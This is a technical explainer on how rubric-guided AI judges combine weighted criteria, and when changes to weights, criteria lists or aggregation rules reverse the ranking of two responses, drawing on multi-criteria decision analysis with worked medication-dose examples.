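# Rank reversal and weight sensitivity in AI judges that score with rubrics

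## What is a rubric-guided judge, and what is a rank reversal?

A rubric-guided judge is a language model that uses a rubric to score or compare responses, usually those of another language model. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that each state one requirement, such as "gives the correct dose" or "stays under 150 words". Developers use these judges when a program can't simply check the answer, as with medical advice, research summaries or everyday chat. Of two responses, the one with the better total score ranks higher. A rank reversal is a change in that order when the responses stay the same. It can happen when someone changes the weights, edits the list of criteria, adds other responses to the comparison or combines the scores differently. Researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the study of methods for ranking options on several criteria, have examined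 such reversals since the 1980s.

### Scoring a response

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a rubric as a way of breaking quality into dimensions such as correctness, completeness, clarity and safety. The judge assesses one criterion at a time. It receives the user's prompt, the response and the text of the criterion, and returns a verdict, most often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework that also accepts ordered levels and unordered categories, and maps every level to a number between 0 and 1. The framework calls the judge separately for each criterion, because a judge that considers all the criteria at once may let its assessment of one affect its verdict on another.

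Rubrics vary considerably in length. ResearcherBench, a benchmark for AI research assistants on which Rao and Callison-Burch test their framework, has 931 criteria for 65 questions, or about 14 each, with weights from 1 for a nice-to-have to 3 for a core finding. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a set of about 20,000 medical questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Applying the right formula and recommending the right dose have a weight of 5 each. Explaining why only a partial correction is safe at first has a weight of 4, showing the calculation and using the patient's data have 3 each, and interpreting the base deficit has 2. A seventh criterion, with a weight of −1, penalises a response that leaves out the risks of overcorrection.

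To turn the verdicts into one number, Gunjal and colleagues use a normalised weighted sum:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, c₁ is the verdict on the first criterion (1 or 0) and w₁ is its weight, the number the verdict is multiplied by before the addition. The result is the response's additive score. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length. When some weights are negative, Rao and Callison-Burch divide by the sum of the positive weights only and limit the result to the range 0 to 1. Under their rule, a response to the bicarbonate question that applies the formula, states the dose and does nothing else scores (5 + 5 − 1)/22, or about 0.41.

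This weighted sum is the default in the field, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). It assumes that each criterion contributes independently and linearly, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) explains. For example, a pass on the dose criterion adds the same number of points whether or not the response passes any other criterion.

### Two answers to a medication question

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller to take while on another medicine. A judge scores two answers against a rubric of five criteria.

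| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 4 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Warns of the interaction | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Uses plain words | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stays under 150 words | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Weighted total | 10 | 6 | 4 | +2 |

Answer A wins by 6 points to 4, or 0.6 to 0.4 after normalisation. If every criterion instead counts the same, B wins by three passes to two, even though the answers and all ten verdicts are unchanged.

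Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* that existing rubric-based judges typically weight all criteria equally. In the medication rubric, equal weights have the odd effect of penalizing a wrong dose no more than a 151st word.

The last column of the table is the difference vector, A's criterion scores minus B's. The margin is the weighted sum of its entries, here 4 + 2 − 2 − 1 − 1 = +2, and its sign decides the preference. A is therefore preferred, but with equal weights of 1 the margin is −1 and B is preferred instead. Criteria on which both answers receive the same verdict don't affect the margin. If A had passed all five criteria, it would dominate B, meaning it would be at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Disputes about weights arise when each answer passes a criterion that the other fails.

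In the medication case, most readers will feel that the dose should count for more, which gives them a reason to side with A. Other cases give no such reason. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. One response names two travel options and mentions the cost; the other picks a single option and keeps to twelve words. If each of the first response's two strengths has a weight of 0.35 and each of the second's has a weight of 0.15, the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the second wins by the same score. The rubric lists the four criteria without ranking them, so both weightings are compatible with it. Both belong to the admissible weights, which are all the weightings that the rubric's writers would accept as reasonable.

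### From totals to preferences and rewards

In a pairwise comparison, the response with the higher total wins. *ExecRubrics* judges a rubric evaluator by how often, over a large number of pairs, it gives the higher score to the response that people prefer. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) lists other uses of the score: ranking candidate responses, selecting good examples for a training set, and serving directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy (the language model being trained) towards responses that score well. Gunjal and colleagues had the policy produce 16 responses to each prompt and used the judge's scores for that group to update the policy.

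All of this requires a total score, which can be produced in two ways that Gunjal and colleagues call explicit and implicit aggregation. In explicit aggregation, the judge scores each criterion and a fixed formula computes the total, as in the medication table. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric together with the response and gives one overall score. For the implicit version, Gunjal and colleagues instruct the judge to consider all the rubric items "holistically" and give a rating from 1 to 10, which a program then rescales to between 0 and 1.

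In a paper presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues label each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. For explicit aggregation, they convert these labels by hand into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. For implicit aggregation, they keep the labels as words and don't specify how much more an Essential criterion counts than an Optional one. The implicit version gave the strongest results overall in their medical and scientific tests. They judge that fixed weighted sums offer more control but can be brittle, and they leave the choice to the practitioner. They do not establish which version ranks more stably.

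Explicit aggregation makes reversals easier to study. Once the ten verdicts on the medication answers exist, a spreadsheet can recompute the totals under any weights without running the judge again. An implicit judge has to read both answers again with the reweighted rubric, and if its rating changes, the cause may be the new weights or the judge's ordinary variation between runs.

### Multi-criteria decision analysis

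MCDA is much older than language models. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for the British civil service, presents it as a way to help decision-makers choose rationally between options when several objectives conflict. An analyst lists the options and the criteria, records how each option performs on each criterion, weights the criteria and computes an overall value. Explicit aggregation follows the same procedure, with responses as the options and verdicts as the performance figures. The guide concentrates on what it calls compensatory methods, in which a good result on one criterion can make up for a poor one on another. The additive score is compensatory, which is why answer B's brevity could offset its missing dose. MCDA also includes outranking methods, which researchers developed for cases where such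 compensation is unacceptable, and lexicographic methods, which compare options on the most important criterion first and use the next one only to break a tie.

A small change in weights can change the winner. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, guidance that the UK government updated in 2024, gives an example in which four policy options are scored on four criteria. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, option A leads option C by 85 to 78.5. Changing the weights to 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent, which moves none of them by more than ten percentage points, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. The guidance covers this under sensitivity analysis, the last step of the procedure, and recommends that stakeholders discuss further which trade-offs matter most to them.

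### Four causes of reversal

Changing the weights is the simplest cause of a rank reversal, and the bicarbonate rubric provides an example, using two sets of weights from the same paper. Suppose two responses differ on only two points: the first interprets the base deficit but omits the risks of overcorrection, while the second mentions the risks but does not interpret the base deficit. Under the numerical weights in the dataset, the interpretation earns 2 points and the omission loses 1, so the first response ranks higher. Under the converted labels, the interpretation is an Optional criterion worth 0.3 and avoiding the omission is a Pitfall criterion worth 0.9, so the second response ranks higher.

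Editing the list of criteria can have a similar effect, because adding, dropping, splitting or repeating a criterion changes how many points each response can earn. A third cause is the presence of other responses. If the judge sees several responses side by side, or if a formula scales each score by the best or average score in the group, adding another response may change the order of the two already there.

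The remaining cause is the rule for combining judgments, because the same judgments can give different totals, and so a different winner, under different rules. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes two alternatives to the weighted sum. Binary aggregation applies a threshold to each judgment and counts the criteria that pass, which produces many ties. Probability aggregation replaces each verdict with the judge's probability that the response meets the criterion.

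A mistaken verdict can also flip a preference. Pan, Yang and colleagues describe an anxious user who asks how to handle an interview. The judge credited a curt, dismissive reply with an empathetic tone, and that reply won 4/5 to 3/5 over a warmer one that people preferred. A better judge would avoid this error, but the four causes above operate even when every verdict is right.

### What MCDA means by rank reversal

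MCDA authors do not all use the term in the same sense. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (Cabral, Giarda and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting reversals by algorithm, defines it as a change in the order of the options when the set of options changes. Under this narrow definition, the switch between A and C in the British example is not a rank reversal. Writers who follow it treat the effect of new weights as weight sensitivity. For instance, *Combined Compromise for Ideal Solution (CoCoFISo)* (2024) reports a "weight sensitivity analysis" that ranked students under 20 sets of weights; one student came first in 15 of them and second in the rest. *A sensitivity analysis approach for some deterministic multi-criteria decision-making methods* (1997) also treats changes in the weights, and in the options' scores, as a matter of sensitivity analysis.

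Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, define rank reversal more broadly, as any change in ranking after a modification that should in principle make no difference. (The AHP, or analytic hierarchy process, is a popular MCDA method that derives weights from pairwise comparisons.) They divide the causes into two groups, changes in the set of options and features of the method, including its scale and how it derives weights. The broader definition suits AI judges better because a reversal affects a developer who trains on the judge's preferences, whatever the cause. In this report, "rank reversal" therefore covers all four causes, and "weight sensitivity" means rank reversal caused by new weights.

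Cabral and colleagues list five types of reversal, following an earlier review of the literature.

| Type | Change to the problem | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| I | An irrelevant option enters or leaves | The order of the other options changes |
| II | A worse option replaces one that was not the best | A different option becomes the best |
| III | An irrelevant option enters or leaves | The ranking violates transitivity |
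| IV | The analyst splits the problem into smaller ones | The partial rankings conflict with the overall ranking |
| V | A criterion on which all options score the same drops out | The order of the options changes |

Transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A judge that compares answers two at a time violates this if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A Type I rank reversal would occur if adding a third, plainly worse answer to the medication question led the judge to rank B above A.

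Type V is the only one of the five that concerns criteria. Mazurek and Calvo present it as a hazard of additive models because removing the uninformative criterion makes the analyst rescale the remaining weights, and in their illustration the top two options then change places. Rescaling alone cannot do this in a plain weighted sum. Suppose the medication rubric had a sixth criterion, a polite tone, with weight 2, and both answers passed it. The totals would be 8 and 6 out of 12. Without the criterion, they would be 6 and 4 out of 10. The margin is 2 points in both cases, so dividing by 10 instead of 12 widens the gap between the normalized scores but leaves the same answer ahead. The order can reverse only if removing the criterion also changes the scores, or the remaining weights relative to one another.

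MCDA researchers disagree about whether a reversal is a fault, and Cabral and colleagues distinguish three positions. Wang and Triantaphyllou, who proposed tests for reversals in 2008, regard them as irregularities that a reliable method should not show. Figueira and Roy replied in 2009 that a ranking can be unstable because the data only loosely determine it, and that the purpose of decision analysis is not to uncover a pre-existing "true" order. In 2020 Yang set that question aside, defined stability formally and proved that certain methods have it, arguing that users need dependable results either way. In the medication example, B overtakes A under equal weights without any error in the arithmetic, because the two weightings express different views of what matters in an answer. It would be a mistake to treat the preference for A as a finding about the answers alone, since it also depends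 on giving the dose criterion a weight of 4.

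## When does a change of weights reverse the preference between two responses?

In the medication example, answer A stays ahead if the weight of the dose criterion falls from 4 to 3 but loses if it falls to 1. The difference vector determines the weights at which the order changes, which preferences hold under any weights, and which hold only while the weights stay within agreed limits. These results apply when the criterion scores are exact and only the weights vary.

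### Dominance and conflict

Write d₁, d₂, …, dₖ for the entries of the difference vector and w₁, w₂, …, wₖ for the weights. The margin is

m = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

The sign of the margin decides the preference, and a margin of zero is a tie. Doubling every weight doubles the margin but can't change its sign, so only the proportions between the weights affect the preference. *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Hamel and Kostner, 2024) therefore considers only weights that sum to 1.

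If A dominates B, no entry of the difference vector is negative and at least one is positive, so A wins under any set of positive weights. But if A is better on only one criterion and that criterion has a weight of zero, the answers tie. Pan and colleagues point out that anyone who wants dominance to settle a comparison must either set a positive minimum for every weight or adopt dominance as a separate rule.

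If neither answer dominates, each is better on at least one criterion, so some weighting makes B win. Raising the weight of any criterion that favours B, with the other weights fixed, steadily shrinks A's lead until it reaches zero at some finite weight, above which B wins. In the medication example, a weight above 3 on the 150-word limit is enough to make B win. Raising the weight of a criterion that favours A can likewise make A win, so there is no settled winner until someone restricts the weights.

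Penalties fit the same scheme once they are reworded as rewards. The bicarbonate rubric gives a weight of −1 to leaving out the risks of overcorrection. This criterion can be replaced by one that gives a weight of +1 to mentioning them. The change raises every response's total by one point, so the margins between responses stay the same. It is worth making before checking whether one response dominates another, because a 1 on a penalty criterion counts against a response.

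How much the weights matter in practice depends on how often each response beats the other on some criterion. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, describe dominance as usually a very poor guide, because in most pairs each option is better in some respects. Pan and colleagues, however, found dominance in 78% of 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared language models on four broad criteria. Perhaps people who like a response tend to rate it higher on every criterion. A rubric with 14 narrow pass/fail items creates many more chances for each response to beat the other on something, so the share is probably below 78% for rubric-guided judges.

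### Changing one weight

Suppose the weight of criterion i changes by an amount Δ and the other weights stay as they are. The new margin is m + Δdᵢ, which reaches zero when

Δ = −m / dᵢ

Any change beyond this point reverses the order. On a contested pass/fail criterion, dᵢ is either 1 or −1, so the required change equals the margin. In the medication example, this means a 2-point decrease in the weight of a criterion that favours A, or a 2-point increase in the weight of one that favours B.

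| Criterion | A minus B | Present weight | Weight at which the answers tie | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | +1 | 4 | 2 | −50 |
| Warns of the interaction | +1 | 2 | 0 | −100 |
| Says when to see a doctor | −1 | 2 | 4 | +100 |
| Uses plain words | −1 | 1 | 3 | +200 |
| Stays under 150 words | −1 | 1 | 3 | +200 |

B therefore wins if the dose weight drops below 2 or the doctor weight rises above 4. Lowering the interaction weight to zero, its minimum, only produces a tie, so no permitted change to that weight alone makes B win. In general, lowering a weight reverses a preference only if the criterion contributes more points than the margin. Here the margin is 2 points, and the dose criterion contributes 4 while the interaction criterion contributes exactly 2.

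Changing one criterion's weight also changes the total, so its percentage share does not change in proportion. Lowering the dose weight from 4 to 2 lowers the total from 10 to 8, and the criterion's share falls from 40% to 25%. Placing the reversal at 20% would overstate the change in share needed to reach it.

Triantaphyllou and Sánchez made this kind of calculation a standard tool of MCDA in 1997, in *A sensitivity analysis approach for some deterministic multi-criteria decision-making methods*. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues, 1998) summarises the approach, in which the analyst varies one weight or one score at a time to find the point at which the ranking changes. An earlier method by Masuda measured how strongly the final scores respond to changes in the data, but a strong response does not guarantee a reversal, because the leading option may still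 stay ahead.

The 1997 method also identifies a "most critical criterion", the one whose weight needs the smallest change to reverse a ranking. BPMSG's *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP*, a guide to software for the analytic hierarchy process, illustrates this with a choice between houses. The neighbourhood criterion has a weight of 18.8%, and lowering it by 8 percentage points would put House B ahead of House A. The guide calls the result stable because it estimates the uncertainty in that weight at less than 1.5 points in either direction.

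For pass/fail rubrics, the smallest absolute change doesn't single out any criterion, because every contested criterion needs the same change. Percentages are more informative. In the medication example, they identify the dose as the most critical criterion, because its weight has to change by only half. Abdussami, Daley and colleagues (2026) use percentages in *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* to test a ranking of 85 retired American coal sites as locations for fusion plants. They exclude any reduction larger than the weight itself. The 85 sites form 3,570 pairs to check, while a group of 16 responses, the size that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, forms only 120.

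### Changing several weights at once

Testing one weight at a time makes preferences look more stable than they are, because a rubric's writers are usually unsure of more than one weight. If the dose weight falls from 4 to 3 and the doctor weight rises from 2 to 3, the medication answers tie at 5 points each. Either change alone would leave A ahead.

A weighting can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each criterion. The weightings under which two responses tie form a flat surface through the origin, perpendicular to the difference vector. A wins on one side of the surface and B on the other. The shortest path from the current weights to the surface runs parallel to the difference vector, and its length is the size of the margin divided by the length of that vector.

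For the medication rubric, this distance is 2/√5, or about 0.89. The path ends at weights of 3.6, 1.6, 2.4, 1.4 and 1.4, where the answers tie at 5.2 points each. No weight has moved by more than 0.4, whereas producing a tie by changing only one weight would require moving it by 2. In Ringuest's (1997) test, a decision is insensitive if the weights that would reverse it are not close to the original ones.

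Distances depend on the scale of the weights, so a percentage is easier to compare between rubrics. Let P be the points A gains on the criteria where it is better, and Q the points B gains on the criteria where it is better. The margin is P − Q. If each weight may be wrong by up to a fraction t, the worst case for A is that its own criteria lose that fraction while B's gain it. The margin is then (1 − t)P − (1 + t)Q, which reaches zero when

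t = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

In the medication example, t is (6 − 4)/(6 + 4), or 20%. Errors of 20% in all five weights can therefore cancel A's lead, whereas an error in the dose weight alone would have to reach 50% to do so. In the campus example, the weights favour the first response by 0.70 to 0.30, so t is 40% and the preference is more stable by this measure.

### The share of weightings that favour one response

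When there are no trustworthy weights to start from, one can calculate what share of all possible weightings favours A. Suppose that A alone passes p criteria, B alone passes q, and all sets of non-negative weights summing to 1 are equally likely. Criteria on which both answers get the same verdict again drop out.

One simple way to draw such weights is to cut a stick of length 1 at p + q − 1 random points and use the lengths of the p + q pieces as the weights. No piece tends to be longer than another, so we can give A the p leftmost pieces and B the rest without changing either's chance of winning. A's total weight is then the position of the p-th cut from the left. A wins if this cut lies beyond the middle of the stick, which happens when fewer than p cuts fall in the left half.

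Each cut falls in the left half with a probability of one half, so the calculation is the same as for tossing coins. Writing n for the number of cuts, p + q − 1, and C(n, j) for the number of ways to choose j of them, the result is

share for A = [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, p − 1)] / 2ⁿ

The position of the p-th cut follows a Beta(p, q) distribution, so the share is the chance that a Beta(p, q) variable exceeds one half.

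In the medication example, p is 2 and q is 3, so there are four cuts, and A wins if at most one of them falls in the left half. This happens for (1 + 4)/16 = 5/16 of all weightings, or about 31%. A wins under the rubric's own weights but loses under more than two thirds of all weightings. Treating all weightings alike favours the answer with more passes because it gives no criterion special importance.

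This treatment is a strong assumption, and "uniform" can mean more than one thing. If every weight is an independent random number between 0 and 1, instead of a piece of a stick, A's share drops to 22.5%. Knowing which criteria matter most changes the share much more. A wins under 74% of the weightings that give the dose the largest weight.

Now suppose the rubric's writers agree on the whole order of importance: dose, interaction, doctor, plain words, length. Every weighting that respects this order is a mixture of five weightings, which put all the weight on the dose, half on each of the first two criteria, a third on each of the first three, a quarter on each of the first four, and a fifth on each of the five. A's margins over B under these weightings are 1, 1, 1/3, 0 and −1/5. Of the five, only equal weights on all the criteria favour B, and B wins under a random mixture with a probability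 of 1/96. A therefore wins under about 99% of the weightings that respect the order, compared with 31% of all weightings.

The 31% is a share of weightings, not the probability that A is the better answer. It should not determine the choice between the two answers when the writers know that a correct dose matters more than brevity.

An agreed order also allows a check that needs no probabilities. The entries of the difference vector are added up from the most important criterion to the least, and if the running total never falls below zero, A can't lose under any weighting that respects the order. In the medication example the running totals are 1, 2, 1, 0 and −1, so nearly equal weights can still make B win. Pan and colleagues applied a partial order to 1,345 conflicting pairs of responses that they had generated with a program. They required correctness to weigh at least as much as completeness,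 and completeness at least as much as each of the three remaining criteria. This settled 496 of the pairs and left 849 undecided.

The coin-toss formula works only for pass/fail criteria and unrestricted weights. In other cases, analysts can estimate the share by drawing many random weightings, as in *Simulation techniques for the sensitivity analysis of multi-criteria decision models* (1997).

### Limiting the ratio between weights

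Writers who can't agree on exact weights may still agree that no criterion should count more than, say, three times as much as another. Let r be this maximum ratio. The worst case for A occurs when each of its p criteria has the smallest permitted weight and each of B's q criteria has r times that weight. Taking the smallest weight as 1, the margin is p − rq. No permitted weighting can do more damage than this one, so A is safe exactly when

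p > rq

If p equals rq, A can't lose but may tie. With equal weights, r is 1 and the rule becomes a majority vote. For criteria scored on a short scale, p is the sum of the differences in A's favour and q is the sum of those in B's favour.

In the medication example, A is never safe because it has fewer passes. B is safe as long as r is below 1.5. A wins under the rubric's own weights because they run from 1 to 4, which puts r well above that limit. With weights from 1 to 3, as in ResearcherBench, a response is safe under every permitted weighting only if it has more than three times as many unmatched passes as its rival. Four unmatched passes against one is enough, but three against one can end in a tie.

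| Passes by A alone | Passes by B alone | Share of all weightings favouring A | A is safe if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 31% | never |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | never |
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 81% | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 89% | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 88% | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 94% | 4 |

The two measures can disagree. A lead of eight passes to four holds under slightly more weightings than a lead of three to one, but a smaller ratio between the weights can reverse it. Random weights tend to average out over a long list of criteria, which makes the eight-to-four lead look secure. The ratio rule allows for the writers' errors all favoring the same response, which could easily happen if, for example, someone has systematically overrated the criteria on style.

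For example, Pan and colleagues let each of the four weights in HUMAINE range from 0.20 to 0.40, so r is 2. When three criteria favour one response and one favours the other, the smallest possible margin is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so no allowed weights can reverse the preference. When two criteria favour one response, one favours the other and the fourth is tied, the smallest margin is 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0, so the two responses can tie.

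### Necessary preference

Instead of using a single ratio to define the admissible weights, the writers may set a different range for each criterion, rank some of the criteria, or know only that certain responses ought to beat others. Robust ordinal regression, a branch of MCDA, handles all of these cases together. Greco and colleagues start from comparisons that a decision-maker is confident about and keep every additive scoring function that agrees with them. They call option a "necessarily" at least as good as option b if it scores at least as high under all the remaining functions, and "possibly" at least as good if it does so under at least one.

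Their method is more general than a weighted sum because it lets the value of a score rise unevenly along a criterion's scale. A pass/fail criterion has only two levels, so its weight is how much more a pass is worth than a fail. For pass/fail rubrics, the method therefore amounts to considering all admissible weights.

To find out whether a preference is necessary, one solves two linear programs. A linear program finds the lowest or highest value of a weighted sum when the unknowns have to satisfy linear limits. Here the unknowns are the weights:

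- minimise w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ over the admissible weights
- maximise the same sum over the same weights

A wins under every admissible weighting if the smallest margin is above zero, and B wins under every admissible weighting if the largest margin is below zero. If the smallest margin is negative and the largest is positive, each answer wins under some admissible weighting. If either the smallest or the largest margin is exactly zero, one answer can tie but not lose.

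Suppose the writers of the medication rubric would accept any weight from 30% to 50% for the dose and from 10% to 25% for each of the other criteria. A's margin over B is lowest when the dose has 30%, the interaction 10% and the remaining three criteria 20% each. B then wins by 60% to 40%, a margin of −0.2. A's margin is highest, at +0.4, when the dose has 50% and the interaction 20%. The preferred response therefore depends on which of the acceptable weights are used, even though everyone agrees that the dose should count for more than any other criterion.

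Statements about trade-offs can settle more than ranges do. Suppose the writers make two judgments. A response that only gives the correct dose is better than one that only says when to see a doctor and uses plain words. A response that only warns of the interaction is at least as good as one that only stays under 150 words. The dose criterion therefore outweighs the doctor and plain-words criteria together, and the interaction criterion weighs at least as much as the length limit. Adding the two inequalities shows that A's two criteria outweigh B's three. The preference for A is now necessary, although nobody has chosen any numbers or looked at the two answers.

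Greco and colleagues show that with no such judgments, necessary preference is the same as dominance. Each new judgment that dominance did not already imply settles at least one more pair. Pan and colleagues prove that widening the set of weights can leave a settled pair open but can't reverse the verdict. A developer who is unsure how wide to make the limits can therefore choose wider ones and lose only some of the verdicts.

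The limits can also protect a particular criterion. In another test on HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues let the weight for trust, ethics and safety rise to 0.55, kept the other three weights at or below 0.40 and gave every criterion at least 0.10. A response that wins on three criteria and loses only on communication style, for example, is still preferred under all allowed weights, because its smallest margin is 0.20. If it loses only on safety, its smallest margin is −0.10, so the preference depends on the weights, even though a simple count of passes would treat both cases alike.

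Sometimes no weighting fits all the judgments. Greco and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker may have made a mistake, have unstable preferences, or reason in a way that an additive score cannot represent. They describe a procedure that finds the smallest set of judgments whose removal makes the rest consistent. Pan and colleagues drew up to four comparisons from each of 80 human raters who had judged responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and only two raters gave answers that no additive weighting could reproduce. Four comparisons are not a demanding test, though, and with up to eight per rater, the number of such raters rose to four.

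Necessary preference compares responses in pairs and may leave many in a group unranked. Hamel and Kostner propose a score that ranks the whole group. For each option, they count how many options it equals or beats under the admissible weighting least favourable to it. Their example ranks students by exam marks and credits earned, with the weight on marks allowed to vary between 70% and 80%. A student with a high score does well at every weight in that range. Scoring higher than another student does not establish a necessary preference, though, because the least favourable weights may differ between the two.

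Both the linear programs and the simpler rules apply only to compensatory scores. Pan and colleagues note that a veto, such as rejecting any answer with a dangerous dose, needs a separate rule. The results also depend on correct verdicts. If the judge wrongly passed A on the dose criterion, correcting that verdict lowers A's margin by 4 points and puts B ahead under the rubric's own weights.

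## What happens when criteria are added, dropped, split or repeated?

Adding a criterion raises its weight from zero and dropping one lowers its weight to zero, so the rules for changing weights also cover changes to the list of criteria. If a new criterion has weight w and the two responses' scores on it differ by d, adding it changes the margin between them from m to m + wd. The order reverses only when wd has the opposite sign to m and a larger absolute value.

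Adding a criterion that both responses pass does not change their order, as the polite-tone example showed, but it does shrink the normalised margin between them. Adding criteria worth 10 points in total that both medication answers pass would halve A's normalised margin from 0.20 to 0.10. A developer who discards pairs with margins below 0.15 would then discard this pair.

Repeating a criterion has the same effect as multiplying its weight if the judge gives every copy the same verdict. "Uses plain words" has a weight of 1 and favours B, so two extra copies produce a tie and a third makes B win.

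| Change to the medication rubric | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | A |
| Drop "warns of the interaction" | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Drop "gives the correct dose" | 2 | 4 | B |
| Add two copies of "uses plain words" | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Add three copies of "uses plain words" | 6 | 7 | B |
| Add two copies of "says when to see a doctor" | 6 | 8 | B |

Splitting a criterion does not change the totals if the weights of the parts add up to the original weight and each response gets the same verdict on every part as on the whole. Either condition can fail. The second fails if, for example, the writers split the dose criterion into the single dose and the daily maximum, with a weight of 2 each, and B has the single dose right but the maximum wrong. B then gains 2 points and the answers tie. The finer rubric gives B credit for the correct single dose, which the coarser one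 did not, so this is not double counting.

It can be hard to split a criterion without changing its total weight. If the writers split "uses plain words" into four parts, each part should have a weight of one quarter, but a scale of 1 to 3 doesn't allow that. If each part has a weight of 1 instead, B wins by 7 to 6 when it passes all four and A passes none. Equal weighting, which Pan, Yang and colleagues found to be typical, causes the same problem because a topic's weight then depends only on the number of criteria about it.

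### Splitting bias in people

People who choose weights freely could correct for this, but experiments suggest that they often give a criterion more total weight once it is split. Decision analysts call this tendency splitting bias and usually study it with value trees, in which a few broad objectives branch into specific criteria.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave participants trees with three objectives, specified by three, four, five or six criteria. Participants gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree. This bias appeared with several weighting techniques, but it was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from overall judgments than when participants weighted the criteria separately. Weber and colleagues attribute the bias to salience,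 meaning that people more easily think of, and so value, what is listed explicitly in the tree.

*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives an example of the size of the effect from a later experiment. When participants weighted two objectives, X and Y, directly, they gave Y an average weight of 0.53. When they instead weighted two criteria under X and four under Y, they gave Y's four criteria a total of 0.64. Equal weights for all six criteria would have given Y 0.67.

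Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that earlier studies drew conclusions about individuals from the averages of large groups. One participant behind the figures above gave Y a weight of 0.77 directly and 0.79 through its criteria, which is hardly a bias. Some people's weights must have shifted, because the two averages differ, but the averages don't show how many. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, looked at individuals and found that dividing a criterion could lower its weight as well as raise it.

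Another explanation, besides salience, is that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little towards their real preferences. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes this, and it fits Pöyhönen's averages reasonably well. When the tree lists six criteria, the equal-weights starting point for Y rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and the average answer rises about two thirds as much, from 0.53 to 0.64. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) review experiments in which people gave minor criteria too much weight and major ones too little, as insufficient adjustment would predict. Their own study of 336 people found that the criterion an analyst uses as the reference point also distorts the weights, but it did not test splitting.

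Pöyhönen attributes this to people choosing numbers that express little more than a ranking. A person might give four criteria 10, 20, 40 and 70 points when the method starts from the least important one, but 70, 80, 90 and 100 when it starts from the most important. The ranking is the same, but the top criterion gets 50% of the weight in the first case and 29% in the second.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out that weights computed from ranks alone can shift even when the person ranking the criteria is perfectly consistent. One common rule averages all the weightings that match the ranking. For two criteria, this gives 75% to the more important and 25% to the other. If an analyst splits the less important one in two, the rule gives 61%, 28% and 11%, so the combined weight of the two halves is 39%, up from 25% before the split. If the analyst instead splits the more important one, and both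 halves rank below the undivided criterion, their combined weight is also 39%, down from 75%.

Rubrics with verbal labels have a similar weakness. Gunjal and colleagues converted the label Important to a weight of 0.7, so splitting one Important criterion into two raises its total weight to 1.4 unless someone lowers the label.

It is unclear how much splitting bias matters outside the laboratory. Pöyhönen knew of no reports of it from real decisions, but noted that practitioners don't check for it. In a small experiment, participants who learned more about the method showed less bias. Ordinary rubric writing seems to me closer to the laboratory, where people fill in weights on paper and nobody questions the result, than to a guided decision workshop.

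### Repetition in generated rubrics

Many developers have a language model write the rubric. A long list with overlapping criteria can overweight a topic even if none of the individual weights is biased. This is separate from any splitting bias the model may have when it assigns weights.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), a method that splits criteria on purpose. A model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, then proposes an initial list of criteria. Whenever more than two of the samples pass a criterion, the model proposes two finer ones, because a criterion that most responses pass does little to separate them. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult response pairs, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

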